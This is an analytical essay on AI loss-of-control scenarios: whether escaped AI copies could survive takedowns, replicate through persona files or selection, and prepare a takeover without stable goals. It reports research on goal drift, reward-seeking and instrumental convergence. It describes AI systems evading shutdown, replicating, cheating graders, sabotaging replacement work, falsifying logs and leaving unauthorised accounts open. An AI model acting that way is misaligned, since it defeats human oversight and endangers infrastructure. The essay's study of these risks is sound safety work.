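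Shutting down the internet would be less destructive, but it would still disrupt finance, public safety and the control of essential infrastructure. It would also be very difficult, because most of the large companies that carry international traffic are probably outside the United States and the physical network has too many connections for anyone to cut them all in time. The system that translates website names into numerical addresses looks easier to disable, since nine of the 12 organisations that run its central servers are based in the United States. But other servers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would keep working for about a day, and a capable AI might use the numerical addresses directly.

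Even a successful internet shutdown would only contain the AI. The copies would find it harder to spread or coordinate, so *b* would fall, but people would then have to find and remove them without the internet. It isn't obvious that *d* would stay high enough to make the shutdown worthwhile.

Vermeer thinks defensive AI is more promising, though still highly speculative. "Hunter/killer" AI would spread to infected machines and remove the rogue AI, which raises *d* in the simple model. "Digital vermin" would fill up spare computing power so that the rogue AI had less room to grow, which lowers *b*. The defenders' AI could have whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to gather computing power from scattered machines. This could be a decisive advantage if more computing power reliably makes an AI more effective.

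But a defensive AI may have to be nearly as free of constraints as the AI it is hunting, in which case people could lose control of it too. Safety restrictions might also make it too slow. Vermeer hopes that the extra computing power would make up for those restrictions, but nobody has tested this. The case for defensive AI is stronger when the escaped model is old and the defenders have a much better one that they can trust.

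*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes between containing an AI and neutralising it. Containment stops the AI from acting freely, perhaps by shutting down networks or data centres. Neutralisation ensures that it can't start again. If people restore the networks before neutralising the AI, it could spread again. At the rates in the simple model, one remaining copy would have a 20% chance of starting a lasting population, and ten copies together would have an 89% chance.

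An AI that expected containment might leave dormant copies behind and wait for people to relax. Gruetzemacher sees only two sure remedies, keeping the restrictions in place indefinitely or replacing the affected equipment, and doubts that anyone would do either unless the damage had come close to threatening humanity's existence. Even an AI that had made no such preparations could return, since rebooted machines may start running it again.

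Gruetzemacher grades responses by how much they would disrupt. Class 0 measures affect at most one data centre. Class 1 includes shutting down clusters of chips or parts of the network. Class 2 extends to power supplies and factories, with catastrophic side effects. The least disruptive chance to stop a very capable AI comes just after it escapes, while it still depends on machines that people can identify. With a widely spread swarm of less capable agents, no single agent is formidable, but there may be no particular data centre to shut down.

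Vermeer is pessimistic about the global options, so nobody should count on a single measure to end the problem once the AI had spread. People might still be able to act at some earlier stages. The study deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, and finds that planning with other countries beforehand could make more options available.

### When people depend on what they would have to switch off

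Some removals would be technically easy but do more harm than people could accept. If hospitals and electricity companies rely on a model, shutting it down could endanger lives. The removal rate *d* then depends partly on how much disruption people are willing to bear.

Stix and colleagues describe a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have so much access that a single malfunction would cause a loss of control. They expect people to create this state mostly by choice, because an AI with more permissions is more useful and companies or countries that hold back may fall behind their rivals. An AI could also create it by getting around the limits people had set.

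They compare the situation to sitting on a powder keg. The spark, or first failure, could be misalignment or what they call a pure malfunction, a fault unrelated to the AI's aims. For example, some early GPT models gave bizarre answers when a prompt contained certain rare strings of text. Such a fault is harmless in a chatbot but might cause harm in a system that runs a power grid.

A long time may pass without anything going wrong, which Stix and colleagues call "suspended" loss of control. They warn that people may not know why. A safeguard may be working, or the AI may still be accumulating resources. Each change in what the AI can do, or is allowed to do, brings a new chance of failure. They conclude that society will very likely lose control eventually unless it avoids the state of vulnerability or keeps the danger suspended indefinitely.

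How soon "eventually" comes in this argument depends on the yearly chance of a disaster. At 0.1% a year, the chance would be about 10% over a century, and people would have time to withdraw permissions or build better safeguards. At 10% a year, they would probably face a disaster within seven years. The argument gives no reason to prefer either figure, so it supports taking precautions more than it supports expecting a disaster soon.

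Stix and colleagues focus mainly on how control is lost. Gruetzemacher's account of what happens afterwards better explains why dependence on AI would also hinder recovery. People who have relied on AI for a long time may lose the skills to manage without it, or may be unable to agree to turn it off. Escaped copies could benefit from this dependence without having caused it, if removing them meant closing data centres that also kept essential services running.

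Gruetzemacher therefore recommends preparing for the shutdowns as well as for the AI, for instance by protecting food and medicine supplies and building spare capacity into the electricity system. Officials would be more willing to order a shutdown if they knew the country could cope with it. These preparations would also help in other disasters, and governments can start them without settling what an escaped AI would want.

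## The case that lasting takeover needs stable goals

A population of AI copies could survive every takedown and still never control anything that matters. To gain such control, the copies would have to keep working towards a goal for months or years. Carlsmith's argument that an AI would keep seeking more power and the story of Sable both rely on long-term goals to explain this persistence. If persistence requires such goals, opportunistic defection is much less dangerous than it looks, because the AI responsible has no reason to carry on.

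### What "stable goals" can mean

People use the phrase for at least five things, and an AI could have some of them without the others:

- One copy keeps its aim for as long as it runs. If its instruction on Monday is to earn money, it is still trying to earn money on Friday, whatever else has filled its context since.
- Many copies have the same aim at the same time, so each can build on the others' work.
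- Successors inherit the aim. A successor might be a retrained version of the model, or a different model that takes over its accounts and notes.
- Only an intermediate aim is stable. What the agents ultimately want varies or keeps changing, but they all go on trying to stay online.
- A group acts as if it had an aim, whether or not its members do. In *AI 2027*, individual copies of Agent-4 accept being shut down, while the collective tries to preserve itself.

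A goal in any of these senses needn't involve an inner wish. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025, *Technical Report*) follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who suggested treating a complex system as having goals if doing so helps predict what it will do.

An agent can also persist in ways that have little to do with its aims. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) distinguishes several kinds of persistence, including resuming an interrupted task, storing memories, retaining learned procedures and keeping credentials after the original job. Those credentials can keep working even if the agent forgets why it wanted them.

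### The argument and its premises

The case for needing stable goals has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Lasting takeover takes many steps over a long time.
2. Those steps pay off only for an agent that values the distant result.
3. Agents whose aims drift or conflict abandon their own work or undo each other's.
4. So an agent that defects once, without stable goals, fizzles out.

The first premise is plausible for an escaped copy, which has to find money, hardware and hiding places before it can seek power. The premise is weaker for an AI that people have already put in a strong position. Agent-4 gets its chips, electricity and authority from its developer, so it has fewer steps left to take.

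The second premise conflates the value of lasting control over people with the value of each step toward it. Lasting control is obviously worth little to an agent that doesn't care about the distant future, but such an agent may still value the individual steps.

The copy in the earlier example earns $30 a day, costs $24 a day to run and can set up another copy for $60. The new copy brings in a surplus of $6 a day, so it pays for itself in ten days. If the first copy is instructed to have as much money as possible in a week, setting up the new one would leave it $18 worse off, but with a 30-day deadline it would gain $120. The longer deadline therefore gives it a reason to replicate, even though it cares about nothing beyond those 30 days.

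The later steps are harder to explain this way. Taking over an electricity grid is expensive and risky, and an agent that supports itself through fraud has no obvious use for one. The second premise is much more convincing as a claim about how an agent turns scale into power than as a claim about how it survives and grows.

The third premise covers two problems, drifting aims and conflicting aims. An agent whose aim drifts may stop halfway, and how much this matters depends on what happens to its unfinished work. The lease on a rented server runs out, but a stored file of weights remains, and another agent could use it. Agents with conflicting aims may compete for the same machines even if none of them drifts. In the *Rogue Replication Timeline*, rogue AIs multiply despite their different aims but never combine to take over. This is only a story, but it shows how the third premise could be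 right about takeover and wrong about growth.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion covers only what the agent and its copies do by themselves. Someone else might continue what they began.

### Whether almost any lasting aim would do

One reply to the third premise is that drift may not matter much, because very different aims call for the same intermediate steps. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) calls tendencies to take such steps "drives" and predicts that any sufficiently advanced AI will have them unless its designers counteract them.

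Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, describes a robot that wants only to win as many games of chess as possible against good players. It can't win any if someone unplugs it, so it resists being unplugged. Money and computing power would help it play better, so it robs banks and breaks into computers. It would also resist anyone who tried to make it care about draughts, because it would then play less chess. It might also make copies of itself and spread them out, so that losing one mattered less.

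Bostrom (2012) developed this idea into the instrumental convergence thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*. According to Bostrom's 2014 version, a wide range of final goals would make the same few things useful: self-preservation, keeping one's goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. If so, a lineage of agents could have stable intermediate aims even as its final goals changed. For example, it could keep gathering servers while drifting from wanting chess victories to wanting paperclips.

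In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow objects that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many things, but trying to become one would take too much time and probably fail. Anyone arguing that AIs will seek resources therefore has to consider the drawbacks of seeking them and what else the AIs could do.

To test the thesis, Gallow imagines a superintelligence called Sia and assigns its desires at random, by giving each possible future a random score for how much Sia likes it. Sia then chooses the option with the best expected score. For any two options, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. When there are more options, or a series of choices, Gallow finds that Sia tends to favour acts that leave less to chance, acts that allow more choices later, and acts that preserve its desires.

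A small example shows the bias towards preserving desires. Sia can keep its present desires and then choose between *a* and *b*, or it can adopt new desires that will make it choose *a*. The three possible futures are keeping its desires and getting *a*, keeping them and getting *b*, and changing them and getting *a*. If each is equally likely to be Sia's favourite, Sia keeps its desires two times out of three.

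Gallow finds no similar bias towards survival or acquiring resources. Even Sia's preference for having more choices can favour risking its survival. Suppose Sia can take a safe option that leaves it no further choices, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, choose again. Randomly chosen desires will more often favour playing, because more of the possible plans begin that way.

These results are a good reason not to treat convergence as a law of rational behaviour. But developers don't choose an AI's desires at random, and Gallow assumes random desires only for the sake of argument. An AI trained on jobs where money and computing power help may want both much more than Sia does. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises the more basic difficulty that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means for a step to promote a goal.

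Even if these criticisms of instrumental convergence are wrong, a lasting takeover still requires a goal that continues after the task is done. Gallow mentions an AI whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or inventing new technology would only delay the milk. Once the milk arrives, the AI has no goal left to protect, so it has no reason to resist being switched off.

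Gallow's method almost never produces a myopic agent, one that doesn't care what happens after a certain point. The method gives futures random scores, so two futures that are identical until next Tuesday and different afterwards will almost certainly get different scores. Gallow's agent, Sia, therefore nearly always cares about what happens after Tuesday. Two agents with different lasting aims may well behave alike, but that doesn't give a new motive to an agent whose aim has ended.

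Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rational agents need not protect their goals. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to pursue a goal of its own. The obvious response is that the chess robot still wants to win at chess when someone offers to change its goals, and it can foresee that accepting would mean fewer wins. This response seems strong for goals about the long-term future, but it gives the milk-fetching AI no reason to object to having its goals changed after it delivers the milk.

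### Why an AI might refuse to improve itself

An AI that did care about its goals might find some steps to power dangerous. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that a more capable AI threatens the AI that creates it for the same reasons it threatens people: the new AI might have different goals and be better at achieving them.

Suppose developers reward an AI for making paperclips, and the AI comes to value bending metal because bending earned the rewards. The AI then trains a more capable version with the same reward. The new version discovers that casting paperclips is faster, and comes to value casting. It makes more paperclips, but by the first AI's values it wastes metal that could have been bent, and the first AI may not be strong enough to stop it.

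The first AI could copy the reward program exactly, but this wouldn't copy what it had learned to value. Those values are spread across billions of numbers that neither it nor anyone else can easily read. Salib cites an experiment in which an AI earned rewards for opening chests with keys. During training there were always more chests than keys, so it learned to collect every key. When researchers put it somewhere with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key.

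Salib expects an AI of roughly human ability to understand this danger before it can solve it, and so to put off improving itself. People might go on improving AI anyway. Salib adds that AIs might sabotage that work to avoid being replaced, which would itself be worrying.

The argument applies much less to exact copies, because copying involves no retraining and leaves the learned values unchanged. But copies with identical values can still be rivals if those values refer to the AI that holds them. If an AI wants to be the one that bends the metal, its copy wants to be the one too. Salib thinks such goals are likely to be the default, since training usually rewards an AI only for what it does itself. Omohundro gives a milder reason for mistrust: each copy will be surer of its own commitment to the shared goal than of the others'.

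This may be less of a problem for agents that get their aims from instructions. An instruction to keep a service running doesn't specify which copy must do it, so one copy may be willing to let another do it instead. Salib also warns that large groups, such as companies and governments, often behave in ways that don't match their members' goals. Even copies that agree perfectly may fail to coordinate.

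Switching to a better model is closer to the case that worries Salib. Escaped agents might adopt a newer published or leaked model whose values could be quite different from their own. An agent with a stable long-term goal would have a reason to hesitate, as Sable does before it becomes superintelligent, but one that only wants more money by Friday has much less reason to care what its replacement will want next year. Stable goals might therefore slow an AI's growth when an upgrade would help it most.

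### How well agents keep their aims

Researchers have started to measure goal drift, a change in what an agent pursues as its context grows or as someone copies, retrains or adapts it. Arike and colleagues put four models from 2024 in charge of a simulated investment fund. They instructed each agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, two goals that conflicted in the simulation. They then used news articles and emails to press the agent to act against its instructions.

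The main drift score measures how much less of its budget an agent put into the right stocks under pressure than without it. A fall from 80% to 60% scores 0.2, and the maximum is 1. When instructions simply stated the goal, agents pursuing profit scored 0.51 to 0.93 and agents pursuing low emissions scored 0.25 to 0.37. More emphatic instructions greatly reduced the drift.

In a harder test, the agents had to pursue profit temporarily and then return to reducing emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, even after 64 rounds and more than 90,000 tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), but it sometimes failed to sell shares left over from the profit-seeking phase. The other models also drifted more by failing to undo old decisions than by making bad new ones.

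Arike and colleagues then tested what caused the drift. When they replaced the profit-seeking phase with an equally long stretch of meaningless text, most of the drift disappeared, so length alone didn't explain it. When they filled the context with examples of the agent giving nonsensical answers, drift increased with the number of examples. This suggests that agents tend to continue patterns in their context, though most of the correlations behind this explanation weren't statistically significant.

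Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the fund experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Apart from minor fluctuations, none of the newer models drifted in 30 rounds under pressure. But when the models had to continue a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted that drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. After a longer run that included a change of goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered fully within ten rounds.

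This matters for an escaped agent that hands its log to a new copy, because the copy may inherit the agent's mistakes as well as its knowledge. However, the effect was much weaker when Menon and colleagues repeated the experiment in a simulated emergency room, where the agents had to put patients in order. Most models recovered there, perhaps because the task was simpler.

The same experiments show that a goal can also be too stable. Menon and colleagues had agents pursue profit for 15 rounds, then rewrote their instructions to favour low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch. A habit of continuing the pattern in its context can make an agent abandon its instructions or keep following outdated ones. An escaped copy whose log was full of server payments might keep making them after it no longer had any reason to.

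Agents can also give intermediate aims too much weight. *Technical Report* calls it "intrinsification" when an AI adopts something useful, such as making money, as a permanent goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an agent that had to collect a key and unlock a door to reach its goal, which it did every time. When the researchers removed the door, the key was useless but still influenced the agent's behavior. This falls far short of adopting keys as a permanent goal, but it is a small sign that an intermediate aim can outlast its purpose.

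Some agents have the opposite problem and stop too soon. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Push Your Agent*, asked agents to collect a set number of valid items and found that they often submitted duplicates or declared the job finished early. Software that tracked progress raised the success rate to 69–78% on one type of task. On another, it raised the rate from zero with the ordinary software to 25–50%. At least some of an agent's persistence can therefore come from the program around the model.

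All these agents got their goals from instructions, so the experiments don't show how stable a goal would be if training had built it into the weights. Goals built in by training are the most relevant to Salib's argument.

### Whether incoherent agents can be dangerous

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, approach the question from the other side, by looking at how models fail. They gave models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split the errors into two parts:

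error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same across attempts, as when it keeps choosing the same wrong answer, and variance is the part that changes. Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as variance divided by total error, so a model that always fails in the same way scores 0, and one whose errors show no consistent tendency scores 1.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors became. Harder tasks take longer, which could explain this, so they also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were more incoherent even though they were about equally accurate.

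More capable models weren't reliably more coherent. Larger Qwen3 models became more coherent on easy questions but tended to become less coherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. In another experiment, the researchers trained models of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models grew, bias fell faster than variance, so they seemed to learn the goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

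Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like "industrial accidents" than the consistent pursuit of a bad goal. This supports the third premise, since an agent that fails differently each time is unlikely to carry out a plan that takes years.

But incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even as the model's behaviour becomes more consistent. Suppose one model has a squared bias of 0.20 and a variance of 0.20, giving an incoherence of 50%. A better model has a squared bias of 0.02 and a variance of 0.08. Its incoherence is 80%, although its variance is less than half the first model's.

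The measure also doesn't distinguish an agent that changes its aim from one that keeps its aim but carries it out badly. Guan and colleagues' worm kept spreading although most of its attempts failed, because other copies tried again. Combining several attempts reduces variance, as Hägele and colleagues found by averaging a model's answers. They note that this is often impractical in the real world, where an agent can't undo its actions. It can retry a failed job application, but probably not a failed attempt to seize a power station.

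Hägele and colleagues also had to use tasks with known right answers, so they couldn't test for hidden goals. They warn that if developers reward the wrong thing, consistent errors could come to dominate as models improve. Their results suggest that an AI is less likely to pursue power steadily by accident, but they are much weaker evidence about an AI whose training has rewarded something close to power-seeking.

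### What fifty rounds of copying would do

Small losses add up over a long lineage. Suppose that in each round an agent makes a copy and adapts it, perhaps by giving it new instructions or some further training, and that the aim survives each round with a probability of 98%. The chance that it survives fifty rounds is

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

If each round preserves the original aim with 98% reliability, about 36% of lineages still have it after fifty rounds. With 99.5% reliability the figure would be 78%, and with 90% it would be about 0.5%. The 98% is invented, since nobody has measured this for escaped agents. Fifty rounds is also a lot. Guan and colleagues' worm reached seven generations at most, and with 98% reliability, 87% of lineages would still have the aim after seven rounds.

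Even with this much drift, the number of faithful copies can keep growing while their share of the population falls. In the simple population model, each copy made 0.10 new ones a day and people removed copies at a rate of 0.08. If 98% of new copies keep the aim, each faithful copy makes 0.098 faithful ones a day, which still exceeds the removal rate. If drift happens only during copying, the faithful group can grow as long as more than 80% of new copies keep the aim. Drifted copies might still hinder the faithful ones by competing for machines or attracting attention.

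The calculation also treats each loss as independent, but copies of one model are likely to share weaknesses. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) found in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* that coding agents drifted more readily in some directions than in others. If copies tend to drift the same way, they might end up with the same new aim instead of different ones.

Drift in the copies' goals comes from what they later read and do, from retraining, and from deliberate changes to their instructions or tools. Copying the weights doesn't add to it, because a computer can check that every number in the copy matches the original, even after fifty generations. An agent can copy its original instructions just as exactly, as the agents in the Palisade experiment did.

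An escaped agent could therefore avoid much of the drift by starting every copy from the same weights and the same original prompt. But those copies would have to relearn which hosting firms ask questions and which sources of income no longer pay. Giving them the log would preserve this knowledge, but might also pass on any drift in it. Retraining or switching to a better model could make them more capable, but with a greater risk of changing what they want. So the agents that adapt best to efforts to remove them may be the least likely to keep their original aim.

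## How a threat can last without stable goals

A threat can outlast the goals of every agent involved if something else keeps bringing the same behaviour back. That could be the model's training, written notes, selection among copies, text that changes other models, people who want the system to keep running, or inertia. It is hard to say how much each of these could do beyond keeping the threat going.

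### The same motive in every copy

If training gives a model a tendency, every copy has it from the start. Suppose a company deletes a copy that cheated on a task and starts a new one on the same task. The new copy may well cheat too, even though it has no information about the first. The effects of such acts can add up across copies, even if none of them planned the result.

Reward-seeking is the best-studied tendency of this kind. During training, automated graders score much of what a model does. A reward-seeking model tries to work out what its grader will reward and then does that, even if its user or developer wants something else. According to Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, the classic reward-seeker pursues a high reward on the current episode, which makes it myopic. Reward-seeking is hard to spot because the model behaves as the developer intended whenever the grader rewards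 that behavior.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to test for reward-seeking. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both then got a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. If the copies behave differently, the model's honesty depends on what it thinks the grader wants.

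They tried this on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. An early version broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task and 24% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, which widened the gap from 16 percentage points to 78. Across 14 coding tests, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, while their attitude to other authorities changed comparatively little.

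Training can strengthen a tendency that nobody meant to reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, trained a very small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded only correct answers. Each question came with a hint from the user. When at least half the training hints were right, the trained model followed almost every hint in a test where all the hints were wrong. Following hints had often coincided with answering correctly during training, so the reward reinforced both.

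Varied training may favour reward-seeking because guessing what the grader wants helps with every kind of puzzle, while a trick for one kind helps only with that kind. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can start very rare and still dominate by the end if the training tasks are diverse enough. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) develops a formal framework for measuring such pressures, which should make it easier to test arguments like this one.

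This kind of motive still needs a situation to trigger it. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes "Hacker Opus", a version of Claude that Anthropic trained on the worst training tasks it could find. Hacker Opus readily cheated on graded tasks. But when someone tried to persuade it to escape to the open internet, it refused, just as the ordinary version did. Anthropic could get it to misbehave in such cases only by telling it that it would be graded and putting a grader in plain view.

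An escaped copy on a rented server has no grader, so reward-seeking might give it nothing to do. It might also behave unpredictably. Højmark and colleagues point out that nothing then ties a reward-seeker's behaviour to what its developers intended. Recurring motives therefore explain repeated misbehaviour inside a company much better than what a copy would do after escaping.

### Notes that outlast their writers

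A new agent often starts by reading what earlier agents wrote. If it finds an instruction to pay for a server by Friday, it will probably treat this as part of its job, whatever the first agent's goal was. It can then add notes for the next agent. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 used a message board and handovers in roughly this way.

A project can also survive a long gap between agents. Suppose that an agent that opens an old file has only a 1% chance of taking up the project described in it. A single handover would almost certainly fail. But if 500 agents open the file over a year, the chance that at least one of them takes up the project is

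1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993

This assumes that the agents decide independently, which copies of one model wouldn't quite do. It also assumes that the file stays where agents will find it. That is the mechanism's main weakness, because people can find the file too, and if they delete or change it, they can end a project that thousands of agents might have continued. Somebody also still has to start the new agents and give them access to the file.

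### Copying the persona and leaving the weights behind

Some agents consist of little more than text files. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a March 2026 essay by eggsyntax, discusses agents that run on OpenClaw, a popular open-source program. A few text files, about 50 kilobytes in all, hold the personality and instructions that distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another. Their reasoning comes from a model hosted by a company.

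Such an agent can replicate without copying any model weights. It gets access to a server, copies its files there, installs OpenClaw, which is free, and runs it. Even with a history and a to-do list, the files would be about a millionth the size of a large model's weights and would upload in about a second. In the essay's harmless example, a user tells her agent to copy itself, and it does so overnight using her hosting account. The same steps become worrying if the user loses interest and nobody is in charge of the copy.

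The copy needs money for the server and the model, although some hosts have free plans. It could try to raise money through odd jobs, scams, or donations. At the time of the essay, many such attempts were failing.

Defenders have a good chance of stopping these agents because the agents depend on many services run by other people. Hosting firms can shut down the agents' servers, and the company that runs the model can refuse their requests. Payment firms can cut off their money, though this is harder with cryptocurrency. The agent software may also have security flaws that defenders can use. But control through the model company is already weaker than in March, since Guan and colleagues' worm ran on an open-weight model.

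The essay compares the danger to that of computer viruses, which cause a lot of expense and trouble but don't threaten civilisation. It predicts scams, spam and wasted computing power. This seems right as long as the agents rely on a hosted model. These agents matter mainly because they could appear sooner than agents able to steal and run their own weights, and so might give people some practice.

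It is less clear that a persona can move from one model to another. *Persona self replication experiment*, from April 2026, tested this with an "Awakened" persona found on Reddit. The researchers first trained GPT-4o to support the persona. With help from Claude Sonnet 4.5, the persona then specified what a successor should learn, and the researchers trained a fresh GPT-4o on 50 conversations written to that specification.

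The original then had to pick its own answer from each of 50 pairs, in which the other answer came from the successor. It was right 58% of the time, which is statistically no better than guessing. However, the successor also had the persona's written prompt. When the successor didn't have the prompt, the original picked correctly 98% of the time. When the other answers came from an untrained GPT-4o with the prompt, the original picked its own only 22% of the time.

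So the persona in this test seems to have come mostly from the text. Training had some effect, since the successor preferred the Awakened identity to six alternatives even without the prompt, whereas ordinary GPT-4o preferred the alternatives. But a persona that is mostly text is easy to copy and edit, and any copy that edits its files may pass the changes on.

### Selection among varied copies

Once copies differ, some will last longer than others. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that evolution by natural selection requires only three conditions, none of which depends on DNA: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster. Agents that edit their own instructions and pass them on would meet all three.

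Agents can spread without wanting to. Hendrycks gives the example of the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat it. The fluke has no plan, but flukes that affected ants this way left more descendants. Hendrycks calls an AI "selfish" if its behaviour helps it spread at others' expense, whether or not it intends anything.

Hendrycks's argument is mostly about companies choosing which AIs to use, and less about escaped copies. A company might tell its AI never to break the law, while a less scrupulous rival tells its own AI not to get caught breaking it. The rival's AI has more options, so it will tend to do better, and other companies will copy the rival. This competition could favour AIs that deceive people and are hard to switch off.

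The Price equation, from evolutionary biology, describes how such a trait spreads. Soubki and colleagues derive the same equation for AI training:

change in average trait = Cov(ω, *s*) + E[ω × Δ*s*]

Here *s* measures how strongly an individual shows the trait, and ω is how many successors it leaves compared with the average. The first term, a covariance, is positive if individuals with the trait leave more successors. The second is the average change in the trait between an individual and its successors, so it is negative if the trait tends to get lost in copying.

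Imagine 100 escaped copies, ten of which happen to have a note telling them to renew their server early. Each month, a copy with the note leaves an average of 1.5 successors and a copy without it leaves 0.9. After one month the expected population has fallen to 96, which looks like good news for the defenders. But the share with the note has risen from 10% to about 16%. After ten months there are about 600 copies, and 95% of them have the note. If a tenth of the successors lose the note each time, its share eventually levels off at 75%. (I.e. the second term in the equation then cancels out the first.)

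Selection can therefore turn a shrinking population into a growing one without any copy planning it. The speed depends on the length of a generation. Hendrycks imagines that millions or billions of AI generations could pass within a human lifetime. But if an escaped copy needs ten days to earn enough to pay for a new one, only about 36 generations would pass in a year, although a copy could edit its notes more often than that.

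*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) also points out that the behaviour that persists among copied agents is whatever their environment rewards. If hosting firms reliably shut down agents that break the rules, the agents left will be those that follow them, but if the firms catch only clumsy rule-breakers, selection will favour skilful ones. Hendrycks accepts that enough coordination between people could prevent the competition that makes selfish AIs successful. The selection argument therefore gives more reason to expect copies that are good at lasting than copies that want to harm anyone.

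### Attitudes that spread through text

An agent's attitudes could also spread to models that are not copies of it. Another agent might read and act on text the agent wrote, or a developer might train a later model on that text. Training could make the attitudes part of the new model's weights, and they could then appear in all its copies long after the original agent is gone.

Some evidence for this comes from an experiment in which researchers told a model to love owls and then had it produce lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also became more likely to name owls as its favourite animal. Bored Panda's *Scientists Taught AI To Love Owls* reports that the study, published in *Nature* in April 2026, found the same effect with computer code and mathematical reasoning. Removing every mention of owls from the training data would not have prevented the effect.

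A small amount of bad text can also have broad effects. Astral Codex Ten describes work from 2025 in which Owain Evans and others trained a model to write insecure code. The model began giving dangerous advice on unrelated subjects and named Hitler as its favourite historical figure.

But the hidden transfer of attitudes generally worked only between models with the same or closely matched starting points. Developers also choose their training data and can train out an unwanted attitude. A later model that had picked up a liking for escaped agents would not know where their servers were or how to pay for them. This mechanism could make new models more willing to help, but they would still need instructions from another source.

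### People who keep it running

People can supply the persistence that an AI lacks. An agent that loses a dollar a day would soon shut down without help, but a fan could keep it going for $30 a month. *Personality Self-Replicators* mentions an entrepreneur who wanted to create and release self-replicating agents. An owner like this would have a lasting aim even if the agents had no stable goals.

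Attachment can be as strong a motive as profit. In 2025, "awakened" personas on GPT-4o persuaded some users to spread the prompts that produced them, and people formed intense relationships with the personas. According to *Persona self replication experiment*, OpenAI first trained its models not to support such personas, then redirected suspicious conversations to another model, and finally removed GPT-4o from its chat interface despite protests. Some users tried to move their companions to other models, but the copies were usually poor.

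OpenAI could do this because it controlled the weights and the hardware and was willing to annoy its customers. Other developers also didn't offer to host the personas. If GPT-4o's weights had been public, its fans could have kept running it.

People's support has limits, though. Someone who loves a chatbot or profits from a fraudulent agent wants it to stay online, but may feel differently if it starts interfering with the electricity supply. Owners also have names and bank accounts, so the police can find them more easily than they can find a program. Human help is probably the easiest way for an AI with no lasting goal to survive for years, but it is a much weaker explanation for why the AI would gain power over its helpers.

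### Inertia

Software can last because nobody removes it. The Conficker worm appeared in November 2008 and spread to millions of Windows computers. Security companies and internet organisations blocked the web addresses it checked for instructions, and its operators fell silent in 2009. Yet in 2015 it was still on hundreds of thousands of computers. Microsoft had released a fix before the worm appeared, but many owners never installed it. The worm kept scanning for new computers to infect, although nobody was exploiting the ones it had already infected.

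Conficker is encouraging in one respect, because a worm with no operators did far less damage than people had feared. It couldn't change its methods, so its numbers fell as owners repaired or replaced their computers. An AI that ran only through inertia would have the same problem, and its expensive hardware would attract more attention. A forgotten job in a large company's data centre could still keep running for quite a while.

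Inertia is most dangerous when combined with something that can act, such as an agent that finds a use for an old file of weights.

### How myopic agents could prepare a takeover

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued in August 2026 that swarms of mostly myopic agents could enable a later takeover. A myopic agent would not work towards something so distant, but its actions can have effects that last longer than its interest in them.

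Suppose a company's agents carry out a million tasks a day, and each agent cares only about scoring well on its own task. One in 100,000 gets a better score by creating an account it isn't supposed to have, and leaves the account open when it finishes. That makes ten new accounts a day. If the company takes 90 days on average to find and close each one, about 900 will be open at any time. The agents that created them have no further use for them, but an intruder or a later agent with a long-term goal could use any of them to get in.

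The same could happen with other shortcuts. An agent might switch off a security check because it is slow, or falsify a log because an honest one would lower its score. If many agents do this, people's defences will be weaker than they think, and their records won't show it. The motives behind these acts can be very modest. Redwood Research uses "motivation" broadly enough to include wanting an opening bracket in code to have a closing one, and stresses that having motivations doesn't imply having a coherent long-term goal.

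So a swarm could do much of the preparation for a takeover, but a person or another AI has to make use of it. This might be a later model with a long-term goal, or a human opportunist. Højmark and colleagues suggest that an extreme reward-seeker might try to seize the reward process itself. But a purely myopic one would have no reason to keep control of that process after the current episode, so even this takeover might not last.

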